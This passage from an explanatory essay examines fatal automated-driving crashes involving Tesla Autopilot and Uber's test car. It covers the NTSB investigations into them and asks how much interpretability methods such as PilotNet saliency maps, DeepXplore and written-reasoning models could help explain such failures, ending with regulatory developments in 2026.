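At 74 mph, the Tesla's closing speed would be 14 mph for a car ahead traveling at 60 mph, but 74 mph for an overhead sign or a truck crossing the road. Software that discards every object whose closing speed equals the car's own speed would discard the truck along with the sign. Only a recording of the radar signal could show whether this happened in Florida.

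### A known limit and a possible surprise

The makers knew about the limit, but drivers did not always learn of it. According to NHTSA, BMW's manual said that its cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual was less specific. It listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle, then warned that the system could fail for many other reasons. A plain sentence about crossing trucks might have helped Joshua Brown if he had read it, whereas a heat map would not have told him anything useful about the limit.

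Tesla's reply to Mobileye suggests that its engineers expected the car to brake for any obstacle both sensors confirmed, whatever its shape. If so, they knew that emergency braking was unreliable for crossing vehicles, but may not have known that a high trailer could also make the more general method fail. That would be the kind of undiscovered failure mode that interpretability is supposed to help find. But an engineer who suspected it could have tested for it without interpretability, by parking a trailer across a test track and driving towards it.

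The NTSB's main recommendations did not depend on which explanation was right. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to prevent drivers from using automated steering and speed control outside the conditions these systems were designed for. It also asked them to find better ways to detect whether a driver was paying attention. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 already had an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head. A planned European rule would require a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, compared with up to five minutes in Brown's car.

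The board also wanted cars and trucks to broadcast their position and speed to each other, so that a car would not have to rely on its own sensors to detect a crossing truck. It cited a simulation in which such a system prevented 19 to 35% of collisions between vehicles crossing at a junction, provided both vehicles had it. In its recommendations, the board did not ask any manufacturer to explain what its image-recognition software had learned.

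If Tesla had limited Autosteer to roads without junctions, Brown would have had to steer on Highway 27A, and he would probably have been watching the road. This limit would have worked whether the camera, the radar or the rule for combining them was at fault. It would not help with an overturned truck on a motorway, where Autosteer would be allowed and the car would still have to detect an unusual obstacle. For dangers like that, developers need to know what the system can recognise.

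### The same collision before dawn

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. As in 2016, the car passed underneath and lost its roof, and its driver died. Autopilot was on, the car was traveling at 69 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

The later crash is a useful test of the explanations because some of the conditions were different from those in 2016. It happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so there was no brightly lit sky behind the trailer. The car was a newer model with eight cameras, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's chip. Neither a bright sky nor the particular pictures in Mobileye's dataset can explain both crashes. Poor contrast could still explain both, since it was fairly dark at the time of the later crash, although the trailer had reflective tape along its side.

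This time Tesla could tell investigators more about what the sensors had detected. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports Tesla's statement that the camera system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that its detections never matched the radar's. Tesla added that emergency braking was not meant for crossing traffic or for preventing high-speed crashes. This is direct evidence that the two sensors disagreed, which the 2016 log could not provide.

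The car had also saved about six seconds of video. Researchers could have run it through the network to examine why the detections came and went, but the report describes no such analysis. The NTSB could recommend a remedy without one because it had already recommended the same remedy in 2017. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, so Autosteer was again running on a road outside its intended domain.

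Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not officially responded to the recommendations. In another investigation, it argued that such limits do not apply to driver-assistance systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. NHTSA said it did not plan to develop a way to verify the limits. The NTSB said that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a check both contributed to the crash.

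Better monitoring of the steering wheel would not have warned the driver in time. He switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the collision, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla had shortened the warning times since 2016, but at that speed the first warning still came only after about 25 seconds. A camera tracking the driver's eyes might have reacted sooner.

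### What Uber's log revealed

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much more investigators can learn when a car records its intermediate results. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. A person sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her. The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

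| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
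| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels were only part of the problem. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted where the object would go. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. A program that remembers her earlier positions can calculate that she will reach the lane in

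6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 seconds.

A program that has just discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions has only her latest position and can't calculate her speed, so it may treat her as standing still. Uber's software also never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross.

The delay made the difference between an ordinary stop and an emergency. The braking needed to stop within a given distance is

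deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance).

From the speeds in the log, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact and travelling at 19.9 metres per second. It could have stopped by braking at

19.9² ÷ (2 × 50) ≈ 4.0 metres per second squared,

ignoring the moment the brakes take to build up force. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, and the figure had risen to about 8.5. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. When a situation called for more, the software waited a second, in case it was a false alarm or the supervisor took over. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, instead of braking as hard as it could.

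Investigators used the log to separate these faults and didn't need a heat map for any of them. Interpretability might have explained why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. But a rule that discards an object's history is dangerous with any classifier whose output sometimes changes, and an engineer could find that rule by reading the code.

Uber later changed the software to keep the history and to brake even when it could only make a collision less severe. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the crash was avoidable, though Uber ran the simulation itself. Because Uber had also made other changes, the simulation doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

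Ordinary tests could probably have exposed the problem. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

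### Looking inside networks that steer

Uber's investigators could read the log because the software worked in separate stages. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such stages. Nvidia built one called PilotNet, with about 250,000 weights. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) worked out which parts of the road it used to steer.

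They averaged the activations in each layer at every point of the image, which gave one map per layer. Starting with the deepest map, they enlarged it to the size of the one before it, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until they got back to the original image. If a lane marking has averages of 0.9 and 0.8 in two layers, its combined score is 0.72, while a patch of sky with 0.2 and 0.1 scores only 0.02. The finished maps highlighted lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars.

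The researchers then tested the maps by moving pixels sideways. Moving only the highlighted parts changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving everything else had much less effect. A similar experiment could have confirmed Pomerleau's suspicion about roadside grass. The test makes these maps considerably more credible than maps that only look sensible.

Such a map is less helpful when the network has missed an object. In the Florida crash, it might have highlighted only the lane markings, and someone would have had to notice that the trailer was not highlighted. PilotNet also controlled only steering, so the experiment provides no evidence about braking.

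*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, describes a program that searches for errors without waiting for a person to notice anything. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree, then changes the image until one of them disagrees. At each step it uses gradients to increase

other networks' score for the shared answer − λ₁ × chosen network's score for it + λ₂ × activation of an idle neuron,

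where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The last term pushes the search towards neurons that earlier tests had not activated, in the hope of reaching untested behaviour. The program can also restrict itself to realistic changes, such as different lighting. In one example, a network steered left correctly on a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it turned right, towards the guardrail.

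The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including three for driving, but activating more neurons is a doubtful goal. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that pursuing it led to fewer detected defects and less natural test images. Comparing networks also can't reveal a mistake they all make. In 2016, none of the dozen carmakers that NHTSA surveyed had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic, so their systems might all have made the same mistake and hit the trailer.

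Some recent driving models generate written explanations of their driving. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short account of the scene and its intended action, then plans a path. Training that rewarded agreement between the account and the path made them 37% more consistent. This makes a car's log more useful to read, but an explanation can match an action without having caused it.

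Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training driving models with and without various kinds of information. The planned driving got much worse when the models were trained without data on the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed when they were trained without the written reasoning. The reasoning in these models seems to have been mostly a by-product, though newer training methods may connect it more closely to the driving.

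Faithful reasoning might not have saved Brown. A model that missed the trailer might have kept its speed and written that the road was clear, which would have accurately reflected its reasoning but not prevented the fatal mistake. Investigators could still have learned from that sentence that the system had not detected the truck, which they had to infer in 2016 from the absence of any record.

### Driving systems in late 2026

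Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities, and regulators still respond to failures partly by limiting where the cars may go. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

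The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong evidence about overall safety. In a statement after the 2016 crash, quoted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla compared one death in 130 million miles of Autopilot with an American average of one every 94 million. One death is far too few for such a comparison, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. But developers can't use even a very good average like Waymo's to predict how the cars will behave at a closed construction site.

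In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which is more capable than the 2016 Autopilot but still requires supervision. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. In six of the crashes, a car had entered a junction on a red light. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in 2024 into four crashes in poor visibility.

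These cases are harder to diagnose than the one in 2016. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single end-to-end network. With a log like Uber's, an investigator could tell whether a car had missed a red light, mistaken its colour or assigned it to another lane. A single network may not produce these intermediate results, so investigators may have to examine its activations, or edit the recorded video and see whether the car's behaviour changes. Interpretability could therefore contribute much more in these cases than it could have in Florida.

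They would also need access to the data, and the public gets even less of it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal American crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. This doesn't establish that either system caused a crash, and outsiders can't tell from the partly redacted federal records whether one did.

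Tesla now carries passengers in self-driving cars. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition claiming that these cars speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition relies on three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the claim is right, driving one of the cars through an active school zone with a speed recorder would confirm it. It would take more work to find out whether the car misses the sign, misjudges the hours or copies human drivers who speed.

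Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, some of which the company may have considered inapplicable. The NTSB's advice to monitor the driver is no use in such a car, because a passenger who sees a truck crossing the road has no brake pedal to press.
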